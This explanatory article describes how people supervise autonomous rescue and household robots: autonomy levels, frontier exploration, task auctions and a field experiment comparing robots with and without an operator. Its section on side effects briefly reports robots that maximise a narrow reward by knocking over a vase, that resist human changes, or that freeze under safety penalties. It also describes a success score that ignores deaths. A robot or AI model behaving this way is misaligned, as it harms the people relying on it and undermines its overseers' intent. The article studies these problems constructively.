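# Human supervision of autonomous robots in rescue work and in the home

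## The two settings and the degrees of robot autonomy

Rescue robots enter collapsed buildings, tunnels and industrial plants that are too dangerous for people. Household robots do chores such as clearing tables and putting away dishes. Both now do part of their work autonomously, in places that nobody has mapped for them, while a human supervisor watches and steps in when needed. The division of work between supervisor and robot differs between the two settings and can change several times within a single task.

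In December 2011, European researchers and fire services staged a car accident inside a real tunnel. They filled a stretch 25 metres long and 10 metres wide with smoke, debris, pallets, barrels and wrecked vehicles. Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues describe in *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue* how crews of three had 40 minutes to assess the scene with a tracked ground robot and a drone. The mission commander and the ground robot's pilot sat in a command post, and the drone's pilot stood in the field. The ground robot's pilot could choose a waypoint (a point on the map) and let the robot drive itself there. Every ground robot pilot started this way, but about five metres in, where the path became harder and more objects came into view, they all took back control and used small commands such as "go left" or drove the robot by hand.

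The more recent kitchen scene comes from *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), in which a robot is asked to bring a red cup to the dining table. Its software splits the job into locating, grasping, carrying and placing the cup, and checks after each step whether it succeeded. If the owner says they wanted the blue cup instead, a separate monitor interrupts the plan, and the software must confirm that the arm has stopped before sending the robot to get the blue cup. This is a design for what a home robot should do. NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, relies more on people. AI models handle some of its tasks and remote human operators do the rest, according to *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026).

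### Six differences between a tunnel and a kitchen

Time is much shorter in the tunnel than in the kitchen. Smoke, injuries and lack of water can kill trapped people within hours or days, so a victim may die while the crew waits for a robot to find a new route. A household robot that gets stuck while clearing the kitchen can usually stay where it is until someone helps, although a lit stove would be an exception.

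Communications are also worse in the tunnel. *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) notes that rubble and thick concrete severely limit the bandwidth between a robot and its operator, and that a cable can tangle. A home usually has a steady internet connection, so an operator can work from far away.

The consequences of mistakes are harder to compare. A rescue robot may pass by a survivor, get stuck in the only passage or disturb an unstable structure. Most errors in a kitchen are minor by comparison, and robot makers have worked on the obvious ones. NEO's hands, for example, sense pressure and slipping, and can shift from pinching a grape to supporting it from below. Vargas (2026) nevertheless judges in *Home robots can already walk* that such hardware needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Boston Engineering,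 which led a study of human-robot interaction at a major robot competition in 2015, notes that a two-legged humanoid is always at risk of falling, while a heavy tracked robot that bumps into a door frame usually stays upright. The humanoid used in the home is therefore the less stable machine, and it works close to people.

Supervisors in rescue work are professionals with assigned roles. In an exercise that Kruijff and colleagues ran in July 2011, loosely defined roles caused slight harm when stress was low, but under time pressure the lack of a protocol could break the team's cohesion altogether. A home robot may have two supervisors who never meet: an owner who is in the room and knows the house but has no training, and a remote operator who is practiced at steering the robot but sees the house only through its cameras.

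The people near a rescue robot are mostly victims and other rescuers, while those near a home robot may include children, guests, neighbours and cleaners. An unconscious person under rubble cannot give permission to be filmed, but the emergency is generally reason enough to go ahead. In a home there is time to ask, and a buyer's agreement with the manufacturer does not amount to consent from everyone who walks into the kitchen. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reports that NEO's reliance on operators has already raised doubts about users' privacy.

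### Supervisory control

Engineers call the arrangement in both scenes supervisory control. In the standard account, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a person gives instructions from time to time and keeps receiving information, while a computer closes the control loop, which means it senses the result of one movement and adjusts the next without waiting for the person. Sheridan listed five jobs for the supervisor: planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. Someone who steers every movement with a joystick is controlling the robot manually, even from a kilometre away.

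Between steering every movement and leaving the robot alone there are several intermediate arrangements. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, describe four modes that one search team, the Australian-led Team CSIRO Data61, gave its operator:

- in teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements directly from a distance;
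- in waypoint navigation, the person picks a destination and the robot works out how to reach it;
- in directed autonomy, the robots plan, move and share out tasks by themselves, while the person assigns particular tasks or marks areas of the map as priorities;
- in full autonomy, the robots work without any input from the person.

The team found that directed autonomy was the most effective mode in competition, and operators used it for 70% of mission time in the team's later field trials.

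A robot can switch between modes during a task. Chiou and colleagues tested whether switching helps by having 24 people drive a simulated robot through a maze of 11 by 13.5 metres and back. Each person did this three times: with a joystick only, by clicking destinations on a map only, and with a button for changing between the two at will. In one part of the maze, the researchers impaired the robot's navigation by adding noise to its laser scanner. In another, they impaired the driver by requiring them to compare pictures of rotated objects while driving. The results supported the idea that a system with switching can outperform both pure teleoperation and pure autonomy in some circumstances. Only the person could switch in this experiment, an arrangement the researchers call human-initiative. In a mixed-initiative system, the robot can also start a change of mode.

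### Measuring autonomy

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from a 1978 report by Sheridan and William Verplank on undersea robots. In the form in which later authors usually give it, the scale has ten levels:

1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
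5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to object, and then acts.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts and reports only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

The tunnel robot drove its first five metres at close to level 7, because it planned its path, set off and gave basic feedback on what it was doing. Once the pilots drove it by hand, it was at level 1. NEO covers a similar range, depending on whether its own software or a remote operator is moving the arms.

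A single number can mislead, however, because a robot may be autonomous in one respect and dependent in another. Team CSIRO Data61's robots chose most of their own exploration tasks, which is level 6 or 7, but at the same time they reported objects at level 4. When they detected an object that might score a point, they sent a picture and a position to the operator, who checked both and decided whether to submit a report.

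In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this problem by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The table applies their model to the two scenes. In the table, a "policy" is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what a robot senses into actions.

| Stage | Tunnel robot in the 2011 trial | Home humanoid running on its own policy | Home humanoid under a remote operator |
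|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Robot scans with laser and cameras; pilot chooses where to look | Robot, with cameras and touch sensors | Robot's sensors; operator chooses where to look |
| Analysing it | Robot builds a map and detects cars; crew interprets the scene | Robot identifies objects and notices slipping | Mostly the operator |
| Deciding | Pilot picks the destination; robot picks the route | Owner names the chore; robot picks the steps | Operator |
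| Acting | Robot for about five metres, then pilot | Robot | Operator guides the arms and hands; robot keeps its balance |

The tunnel pilots took back control of the last stage and part of the third, but the robot's sensors went on gathering information as before. Kruijff and colleagues suspect the pilots did this partly because the autonomous navigation was slow and sometimes failed, and partly because the robot did not adequately explain its failures, which gave them little reason to trust it. More capable software would address only the first problem.

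*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* instead measures how much responsibility a person hands over. Its lowest level, L1, is a single action such as grasping a cup. L2 is a complete task, L3 is a workflow of several tasks, and L4 is a standing role, such as having breakfast ready every morning without a fresh request. A robot can rank high on one kind of scale and low on the other. It might clear a whole kitchen (L3) while asking for approval at every step, or pick up one cup (L1) without telling anyone.

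Two phrases are commonly used to summarize these levels. In the strict sense, a person is "in the loop" when the robot waits for approval before it acts, as at level 5, and "on the loop" when the robot acts without waiting but the person can object or interrupt, as at level 6. They differ mainly in timing. A request for approval can wait until the supervisor has looked at it, but an objection is useful only if it arrives in time to prevent damage, such as a broken glass, so a supervisor on the loop needs a fast connection and has to be paying attention. Roboticists often use "human-in-the-loop" more broadly, for any arrangement in which a person can approve, correct or take over the robot's actions while it works, and both scenes fit this broader sense.

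### From the World Trade Center to home humanoids

One of the first widely recognised deployments of rescue robots was at the collapsed World Trade Center in 2001, where operators drove small tracked machines into gaps in the rubble. Robots also did inspection and removal work at the Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 accident. Control methods changed slowly. In 2016, Chiou and colleagues wrote that robots in hazardous places were mostly teleoperated, through interfaces that had not changed greatly in more than 30 years.

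The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to speed up progress with competitions. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, with trials in 2013 and finals in 2015, required robots, most of them humanoids, to drive a vehicle, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a wall with a drill and cross rubble. DARPA degraded the connection between robot and operator during some tasks, partly to favour teams with more autonomy.

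Boston Engineering's researchers found little correlation between a team's autonomy and its performance, and looked instead at the effort each action demanded of the operator. To make a robot walk, one operator might mark a destination and let the software generate the footsteps, another might steer in a direction, and a third might place every footstep by hand. Successful teams used very different amounts of autonomy, but they found ways for their operators to think about the task rather than the robot's limbs. Among highly trained teams, those that simulated a movement before executing it were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. The operators were mostly developers using interfaces they had built themselves, so the figures are weaker evidence of how a firefighter or a homeowner would manage.

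The competition also exposed weaknesses in the humanoid robots of the time. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), these helped turn developers towards four-legged robots, which most finalists used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge of 2019 to 2021. In this challenge, robots searched tunnels, underground city spaces and caves. The deciding run took place in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 hidden objects, including backpacks, phones and mannequins representing survivors, and scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres. Teams could submit only 45 reports, so it was worth the operator's time to check for false alarms. Team CSIRO Data61 tied for the top score but came second because its last detection was later.

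Humanoids then returned as a home product. 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. In July 2026 Mielnik expected the first robots to reach American homes at the end of the year, initially without full autonomy. In October Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described a robot that was already on sale but relied on an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

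The software may be catching up quickly. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, general-purpose AI models matched or exceeded specially trained policies on many robotics benchmarks. It warns that results are hard to compare because existing evaluations differ in the knowledge and number of actions they allow the model. It also lists the challenges a robot faces in the physical world, including the need to react quickly and irreversible consequences.

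### How people control robots in real disasters

In late June 2026, two earthquakes struck Venezuela and killed more than 6,000 people, according to the radio station KTTZ (2026). A team from Carnegie Mellon University flew in with snake robots, long, jointed machines that can enter narrow gaps. CMU's *Snake robots support earthquake search and rescue in Venezuela* reports that rescuers in the coastal area of La Guaira knew people were missing, but not where in the huge debris field to concentrate. The robots' supervisor, an expert from the laboratory that had developed them, operated them and also made repairs as equipment failed and conditions kept changing.

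The label "autonomous" can mean little on site, as the response to a tunnel collapse in the Indian state of Telangana shows. The collapse trapped eight people in February 2025. In March, officials announced an autonomous hydraulic robot for removing debris, according to Telangana Today's *Robot helps speed up rescue operations at SLBC tunnel* (2025). Nine days later the robots were still not fully operational, which was attributed to network and technical problems in Telangana Today's *SLBC rescue operations* (2025). Kruijff and colleagues cite a rule that every robot in the field will fall short of the autonomy its designers intended. The safety researcher David Woods and colleagues named the rule after the rescue-robot pioneer Robin Murphy.

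A slightly earlier emergency shows most clearly how this happens. After a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas remained in a damaged reactor. A valve beside it had to be opened to let in an inert gas, but no person could safely go within about 200 metres. In *Lessons from the Field*, Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) describe sending in a tracked robot with an arm. They practised on a similar valve in another building and had the plant's locksmiths make an extension for the arm with a loop of metal rope at the end, which could pull a lever even if the loop was slightly out of position.

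The researchers had to leave behind their sensor module for this robot, which had a laser scanner, thermal cameras and software to assist the operator. The module was not sealed against corrosive air and water, and it needed a Wi-Fi link that they could not set up over that distance in the time available. Only the manufacturer's low-bandwidth radio could reach the robot, using two repeaters on nearby roofs, and it carried little more than basic video and steering commands. The operators therefore teleoperated the robot all the way.

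At the German plant, the assistance software needed a better communications link than plain steering did, and the weak connection left the operators with more work. This complicates a common argument for autonomy, made in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, that legged robots need advanced autonomy without a human in the loop because communications in the field are unreliable.

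They managed it with help from a member of the plant's crisis team, who watched the camera images, confirmed which reactor was the right one and helped pick out the valve. A drone meant to provide a second view inside the building lost its radio connection, so the fire brigade used another drone outside to read a flowmeter and confirm that the gas was flowing. The robot had taken about ten minutes to cover the short distance to the valve. Lichtenfeld and colleagues think waypoint navigation would have been particularly useful because the reactor's location was known beforehand.

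## How a robot explores and pursues a goal, and where a person steers it

The crew at the German chemical plant knew which valve they had to reach. In most searches, nobody knows where the victims are or what the inside of a partly collapsed building looks like, so the supervisor has no obvious waypoint to give. The robot has to choose its own next destination repeatedly, usually by frontier-based exploration. A frontier is the boundary between mapped free space and unknown space. *Situation Aware Frontier Prioritization for Quadruped Search and Rescue* (Farias, Martin and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1997 paper by Brian Yamauchi.

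### Exploring one frontier at a time

The robot needs a map to find a frontier, and underground it has no satellite signal from which to work out its position. It therefore builds the map and locates itself in it at the same time, a process called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The robot matches each new laser scan against earlier ones to work out how far it has moved, then adds the scan to the map from its new position. A simple map is a grid in which each cell is marked as free, occupied by an obstacle, or unexplored.

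Team CSIRO Data61 had trouble with stairs when mapping software failed to distinguish "occupied" from "unexplored" space. When one of the team's four-legged robots stood on a platform and could see the floor below but not the steps leading down to it, the software supplied with the robot extended the lower floor to the platform's edge. The result looked like a sheer drop, so the robot never got close enough to see the steps. The team's own software treated the hidden area as unknown, so the robot moved towards the edge to look.

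Once it has a first map, the robot repeats a short cycle:

1. It finds the free cells that border on unexplored ones and groups neighbouring cells into frontiers.
2. It estimates how much new area it would see from each frontier.
3. It works out the cost of getting there, usually the length of the shortest safe path.
4. It subtracts the cost from the expected area and drives to the frontier with the highest score.
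5. It scans, updates the map and starts again, until no frontier remains or time runs out.

Suppose a robot in a corridor must choose between two frontiers. Frontier A is a nearby doorway and should reveal 30 square metres at a travel cost of 10. Frontier B is at the far end of the corridor and should reveal 60 square metres at a travel cost of 50.

| Frontier | Expected new area | Travel cost | Score | Score after a supervisor doubles the value of B's area |
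|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 10 | 70 |

Without intervention, the robot goes to A, which scores 20, rather than B, which scores 10. A supervisor who has reason to think that survivors are near B can redirect the robot without a joystick by doubling the value of the area there. B then scores 120 − 50 = 70, so the robot goes to B first.

Area and distance have different units, so someone has to decide how many square metres a metre of travel is worth. *SAFARI* (2026), a system for inspecting hazardous places, expresses this choice as a single number, α, between 0 and 1. The score is (1 − α) times the expected gain, minus α times the distance. With the figures in the example, the robot prefers B if α is below about 0.43 and A if it is above, so whoever sets α before the mission partly steers the robot.

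The expected area is an estimate. One common method is to draw evenly spaced lines outward from the frontier across the map and count the unexplored cells each line would cross. Team CSIRO Data61 tried such estimates but abandoned them because they drew robots towards open areas and away from narrow tunnels and tight doorways, which were often critical in the competition. The team gave every exploration task the same reward, so tasks differed only in path cost.

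Farias and colleagues kept the estimate of new area but added other terms to the score. A frontier gains points if the robot has seen the surrounding region poorly, and loses points for difficult terrain as well as distance. It also gains points for every possible sighting of a victim nearby. These points rise with the detector's confidence and fall with distance along a bell curve, so the robot moves closer for a second look at a faint shape that might be an arm.

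They tested the score on a simulated four-legged robot, with 20 runs per method in each of two indoor scenes. In the cluttered scene, the robot using their score completed all 20 runs. A robot that always went to the nearest frontier completed 18, and one that followed expected new area completed 14, although it travelled about 91 metres on average against 57. In the simple scene, the robot that followed expected area completed 19 runs and the one using their score completed 15. Differences of one or two runs out of 20 could easily be chance, but the poor result for expected area in clutter is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with what Team CSIRO Data61 found underground.

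### How robots bid for tasks

When several robots each follow their own scores, two may set off for the same doorway. Many teams prevent this with an auction. Each robot calculates the value of doing a task itself, and the robot with the highest value gets the task.

In the corridor example, suppose that a second robot is already near the far end, with a travel cost of 15 to B and 40 to A. It scores 60 − 15 = 45 for B and 30 − 40 = −10 for A, so it wins B with a bid of 45, and the first robot takes A with a bid of 20. If the supervisor doubles the value of B's area, the second robot's bid for B rises to 105 and the first robot's to 70, so the assignments stay the same. The supervisor indicates only that the area matters, and the auction assigns it to the robot that can get there soonest.

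Team CSIRO Data61's robots run the auction among themselves, so two robots deep in a tunnel can keep dividing up the work after losing contact with the base. Each robot generates its own list of exploration tasks. The software treats tasks that are close together as the same task, so a robot must outbid its neighbour to explore the same spot. It also reduces the value of a task if the robot's route back to the base overlaps with another robot's, which encourages the team to spread out where tunnels branch. Robinson and colleagues add that the robots can finish each other's work, so if one robot passes a junction and follows only the left branch, any other robot can take the right one.

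The team's bids use time in place of distance. A task loses a fixed percentage of its remaining reward for every second until the robot expects to complete it. If the loss were 1% per second, a task worth 100 points would be worth about 55 to a robot that needed a minute. At that rate, a supervisor who doubled a task's reward would change the bidding as much as if the task were 69 seconds closer.

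*PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an auction adds. The paper calls the central program that runs the auction a "supervisor", but it is a planning algorithm and no person takes part. The program calculates each bid by multiplying the reward for the type of task by the robot's suitability for it, then subtracting the distance and a penalty for crowding other explorers. It reopens the bidding after certain events, such as a robot discovering a victim.

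The researchers ran teams of four simulated robots on 216 maps, each with 20 victims who did not move and a fire that spread. Robots that worked separately found every surviving victim within the time limit in 50.5% of runs. Robots that pooled their maps did so in 75.9% of runs, and in 91.7% when the program also assigned tasks by auction. More than half of the improvement therefore came from sharing maps alone. This matters in rubble, where a weak radio link may cut off both the sharing and the assignments.

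### Priority regions and other ways to steer

A priority region is an area that the supervisor marks on the map to change the value of the tasks connected with it. Robinson and colleagues describe one kind that applies to tasks inside the region and another that applies to any task whose path crosses it. The second kind is particularly useful where nobody knows how far a space extends. For example, a supervisor who wants the team to search a side tunnel cannot outline it if it is not yet on the map, but can draw a small region across its mouth. Every frontier the robots later discover beyond that region gains priority.

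The corridor example shows that it can be hard to judge how much a region should raise the value of its tasks. Raising the value of B's area by slightly more than a sixth would have been enough to send the robot there. Doubling it also sends the robot to B, but the robot will then prefer a similar frontier in that area to A even at a travel cost of 99. The supervisor sees the robot turn towards B in both cases and cannot easily tell how strong the instruction was.

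A waypoint's effect is easier to predict because it sends one robot to one place, but the supervisor has to give another when the robot arrives. Team CSIRO Data61 also allowed less exact waypoints where precision did not help. Its drone could accept a precise point in space, which was useful for getting through a small opening, or a point on the floor plan with the height left open. The operator could also draw an upright plane across a tunnel, and the drone would fly until it reached any part of it. This let the operator give an instruction such as "go about 100 metres down and then turn left" in a tunnel that nobody had seen. These kinds of steering helped in the team's field trials, where robots with an operator found more objects than robots without one.

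In the corridor example the robot chooses one frontier at a time. *Learning Semantic Priorities for Autonomous Target Search* (Lodel, Wilde and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a planner that arranges all the known frontiers into a tour. For each possible order, the planner multiplies the distance travelled to reach each frontier, counted from the start of the tour, by that frontier's priority. It adds up the results and picks the order with the lowest total. Suppose A is 10 away and B is 50 away in the opposite direction, so they are 60 apart. If they have equal priority, going to A first gives 10 + 70 = 80 and going to B first gives 50 + 110 = 160, so the robot starts with A. It starts with B only if B's priority is more than five times as high as A's. Because the tour includes both frontiers, a supervisor's wrong hunch about B delays the search of A but does not cancel it.

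Lodel and colleagues' system prioritises frontiers by the objects near them. In a damaged factory, for example, desks and shelves suggest an office or a storeroom, where workers are likely to have been. An expert can redirect the robot with waypoints, and the system uses those choices to estimate which objects the expert considers promising. In simulated buildings that were new to the system, it found the target faster than a planner that tried only to cover ground. The experts were also simulated, and the rules they followed were probably much tidier than a firefighter's judgement.

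A supervisor could also say what matters. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (Ravanbakhsh and Moradi, 2026) uses a language model to turn remarks such as "victims may be near staircases" into roles and strategies for a team of drones and ground robots. They report 20 to 30% higher rescue rates, but only in simulation. A spoken instruction takes less effort than drawing a region but is vaguer, since someone still has to decide what counts as "near" and how to weigh a staircase against a closer doorway.

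### Exploring and remembering a home

In an ordinary home, a robot can guess where to look for an object from the type of room, because beds are in bedrooms and milk is in the refrigerator. *Room-Mediated Co-occurrence for Zero-Shot Object-Centric Semantic Navigation via Frontier Scoring* (2026) ranks frontiers by how likely they are to lead to the room where the requested object belongs. A robot looking for a bed would pass an open kitchen and take a corridor with a bedroom at the end, even if the kitchen had more unmapped floor.

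Another approach uses a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to choose the next frontier. In *Autonomous Frontier-Based Exploration with VLM Guidance* (2026), the model receives a picture of the map with numbered frontiers, picks one and explains its choice. It directs the robot as a rescue supervisor does by setting a waypoint. A person can check the explanation, but a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that the choice was good.

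A home robot, unlike a rescue robot, will work in the same rooms for years, so it benefits from remembering them. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in September 2026 with a Unitree G1 humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. The researchers, from Stanford University and the California Institute of Technology, first told the robot that it was a kitchen robot and asked it to explore. OpenAI's Astra model chose the viewpoints, while the robot recorded video, laser scans and its joint positions. Astra then used the recordings to build a digital twin, a three-dimensional simulation of the kitchen, which the system can consult about places the robot cannot currently see.

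Many humanoids use three layers of software. A vision-language model interprets the request, a second trained network turns its decisions into movement commands, and a controller moves the body and keeps it balanced. HomeBody omits the second network, and its vision-language model directly calls ready-made skills: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer and pick from a drawer. To open a drawer, for example, the robot lines up with the handle, hooks it and walks backwards. Each skill returns a success or failure result, so the model can try again or change its plan. A person supervising the robot can also follow a list of named skills and targets much more easily than a stream of joint movements.

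The robot carried out two requests that left out many details. The first was to put all the coffee bags "in the middle" and throw away the milk and orange juice cartons that had gone bad. The robot gathered the bags on the kitchen island and made repeated trips to discard the cartons. In the second, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to get it and throw out the bad carton. The medicine was out of view in a drawer, which the robot found using images it had stored while exploring. It opened the drawer with its right hand, handed over the medicine, and then threw out the carton with its left.

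Nobody had trained the system on that kitchen or scripted its individual movements, so this is real progress on handling vague requests. Two demonstrations are too few to show how often the robot would fail, how often a person would have to intervene, or what it might knock over. The robot is also slow at some tasks. The researchers sped up their clip of it taking an object out of a drawer by up to 14 times.

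In a similar, later experiment in November, described in *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), GPT-6 Astra guided the same type of humanoid from a corridor to a bed, on to an area with fruit and vegetables, and back to the bed. The researchers switched off some of the lights before the robot returned. The model pointed to a destination on an overhead map, and conventional software calculated a path and checked it for collisions. The bed stayed in place, but people in a household often move things, and a robot that relies on an old image may open the wrong drawer.

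These systems leave less for a person to do during exploration. In HomeBody the model chose the waypoints, and in both kitchen tasks the person mainly contributed a sentence or two about the goal. If that description is incomplete, better navigation will not correct it.

### When better exploration does not serve the goal

In *PA-SaR*, Dimša and colleagues ran 100 pairs of simulated missions with ten victims each. One mission in each pair used the auction program and the other did not. Each team had three explorers and one robot that could guide victims to an exit. The teams with the program mapped both half and 90% of the area sooner, but they rescued 2.21 victims on average, compared with 2.83 for the teams without it.

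Both teams had only one rescuer, so a shortage of rescuers cannot explain the difference by itself. The program also sensibly gave rescue tasks a higher reward than exploration. It looks more suspicious that only the rescuer's own scans could create a rescue task. When one of the three explorers found a victim, the team's search results improved, but the program sent nobody to help. The program also spread the robots farther apart. The experiment does not establish which of these features, if any, caused the loss.

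The result illustrates why someone has to monitor progress toward the goal, but it isn't evidence that human supervision leads to more deaths, since the program was the only supervisor. A person who heard that an explorer had found a survivor could redirect the rescuer at once, or ask why it was still mapping corridors, but only if their screen showed rescues as well as the growing map.

A measure of success can also leave out deaths. In the earlier comparison of search teams, a run counted as complete when the robots had found every victim who was still alive, provided there was at least one. Victims who died in the fire before a robot reached them were not counted, so a team could reach 100% partly because people had died. Dimša and colleagues point out this limit on their figures, but an algorithm trained to maximise such a score would not correct for it.

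### Side effects and irreversible actions

A robot can also do exactly what someone asked and cause damage along the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave what became a standard example, a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its reward depends only on moving the box, and a vase of water stands in the shortest path, the robot will probably knock over the vase. It loses no reward for damaging something the designer left out of the goal.

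A penalty for broken vases protects only vases. The robot could still damage the walls or short-circuit a socket, and nobody can list everything in a home that it should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment, but found difficulties with each version.

The simplest version compares the room with how it looked at the start. A robot with this penalty would resist changes that people make. If its owner took a cup out of the cupboard, the robot would have a reason to put it back. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot is then not penalized when its owner moves the cup, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot in the middle of a task. If it is carrying a heavy box, stopping suddenly may mean dropping it.

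A third proposal is to keep the robot out of positions from which it could easily do harm. For instance, it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it had no plan to spill any. The difficulty is measuring the robot's potential influence. One mathematical measure counts how many distinguishable outcomes the robot can bring about. A button that cuts the power to a million homes scores low on that measure because it has only two settings. A badly designed penalty on influence could even reward the robot for smashing a vase now, since that would remove its power to smash the vase later.

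A robot could also treat its instructions as incomplete evidence of what people want, and avoid large changes whenever it is unsure. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports promising results for this idea on toy problems and offers a simple test of side effects. In the test, a box blocks a simulated robot's path to a goal. The robot's reward depends only on reaching the goal. A separate score, hidden from the robot, drops by 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and by 10 if it ends up in a corner. The test treats both positions as irreversible. A reversible mistake is less serious because a person can correct it afterwards, though this takes some time and causes some annoyance.

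In practice, penalties can also discourage a robot from acting at all. In *PA-SaR*, Dimša and colleagues trained a more recent search robot with direct penalties for entering dangerous terrain and fire. It tended to stay inactive, and they had to redesign the reward. They found a similar conflict between safety and completing the search in robots that planned their routes. One planner did not account for the robot possibly slipping sideways. It found all the victims in 97.2% of runs, but did so without a collision in only 50.2%. Another kept a one-cell safety margin everywhere and completed only 35.0% of runs, because the margin ruled out many narrow passages. A third used the margin only where the robot judged the ground to be risky, and completed 81.2% of runs without a collision.

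The best of these planners was cautious only in some places, and a supervisor can be selective in the same way. Team CSIRO Data61's robots could carry small radio relays and drop them to extend communications. The team wrote software to drop a relay automatically when the signal became weak, but did not use it in competition because a misplaced relay could have made a narrow tunnel impassable. The operator decided when to drop relays, while the robots chose their own way through the tunnels.

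A kitchen robot could follow the same principle with the cartons. If it puts a coffee bag in the wrong place, someone can easily move it back. Throwing away good milk costs a little money, and throwing away medicine by mistake could do real harm if nobody noticed before the rubbish went out. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a cleaning robot should discard stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones, because a phone probably belongs to someone. Likewise, a robot that cannot tell whether the milk has gone bad could leave the carton on the counter for its owner to check.

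## What a human supervisor adds, and when stepping in does harm

Supervisors can redirect a search robot or free it from a corner, but they also take time to decide, make mistakes and sometimes overrule software that was working well. One way to test whether they help on balance is to run the same search with and without a supervisor. Robinson and colleagues did this with real robots, after reviewing the records of four earlier runs.

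### The same search with and without an operator

The four one-hour runs took place in natural caves at Chillagoe in Queensland, where Team CSIRO Data61 held its own event after DARPA's was cancelled because of COVID-19. The team found 16 of 44 hidden objects, finding four in each run. Its robots detected 14 of them, and the operator identified the other two by inspecting the map. The operator drove robots manually for less than nine minutes in four hours, or 3.6% of the time, usually to get them into a new area. Because the robots had needed so little help, the researchers wondered whether they could work without any.

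They tested this at a site in Brisbane with twelve 30-minute missions, in six matched pairs over three days. In each mission, three robots searched for 16 objects, except in one pair of missions that used four robots. The two operators had each done about 100 earlier runs. In one mission of each pair, the operator could set waypoints, mark priority regions or take over a robot completely. In the other, the operator launched the robots and then had to leave them alone, even if they got stuck.

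| Measure | Operator directing | Robots exploring alone | Change with an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 | +11.1% |
| Area covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² | +11.2% |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m | +13.6% |
| Average time to first detection | 2:24 min | 3:02 min | −21% |
| Average wait before the operator reviewed a detection | 1:43 min | 1:08 min | +51% |
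| Average time from review to scoring | 1:41 min | 0:31 min | +226% |
| Emergency stops | 2 | 3 | too few to compare |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the robots exploring alone. The paper's own percentages for objects, area and distance are slightly lower (10.5% for objects, for example) because they are relative to the average of the two conditions.

Operators spent 70% of mission time in directed autonomy and 12% in full autonomy. Teleoperation took up little of the time, though the paper gives two different figures for it, 1.25% and 7.6%. With an operator, the distance travelled grew proportionally more than the area explored, so each metre of travel revealed slightly less new ground (1.87 square metres, compared with 1.91 without an operator). The operators seem to have helped mainly by keeping the robots moving, since the routes were no more efficient.

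### Where the nine extra objects came from

Even when the robots explored on their own, an operator checked every detection, as in the other condition, because the team had made its object detectors sensitive and they raised many false alarms. The 81 objects were therefore found by robots that chose their own routes and a person who picked out the real finds. The experiment measures what a person adds by directing the robots, but it can't show how the robots would have done without an operator.

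The rules for checking also differed. When the robots explored alone, the operator could not correct a wrong label or position, even if the picture made the mistake obvious. In the directed missions the operator could make such corrections, and one gave himself a point for an object that the robots had placed badly on the map. Two more objects went unscored in an autonomous mission because they were classified after the 30 minutes had run out. The two conditions differed by only nine objects, so details like these matter to the comparison.

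Much of the remaining difference came from a few difficult spots. On one course, an added obstacle left only a narrow gap, and the robots exploring alone struggled to cover the ground beyond it. One operator thought a person needed to drive the robot past a chair and a little farther, or give it a couple of waypoints, so that it would start generating exploration tasks again. The software also had trouble outdoors, where it detected huge frontiers and kept trying to explore them, even when a person could tell at a glance that the robot had already seen enough of a field.

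On the course for the last four missions, by contrast, the robots covered equivalent ground with and without an operator. In the final pair, the robots exploring alone found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the team with an operator, who said afterwards that the robots had done exactly what he would have done. In the first pair, the operator's team had reached 15 objects eleven and a half minutes sooner. The average gain of 11% therefore combines large gains on some courses with none on others, and six pairs and two experts are too few to show how it would carry over to another site.

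Having operators direct the robots has a real drawback, because they took 35 seconds longer to get to a picture that might show a survivor. Part of this gap may come from the order of the missions. The directed mission always came first, so by the autonomous mission the operators had already seen the course and many of its objects, and could probably recognise them faster. They also had no instructions to review pictures quickly.

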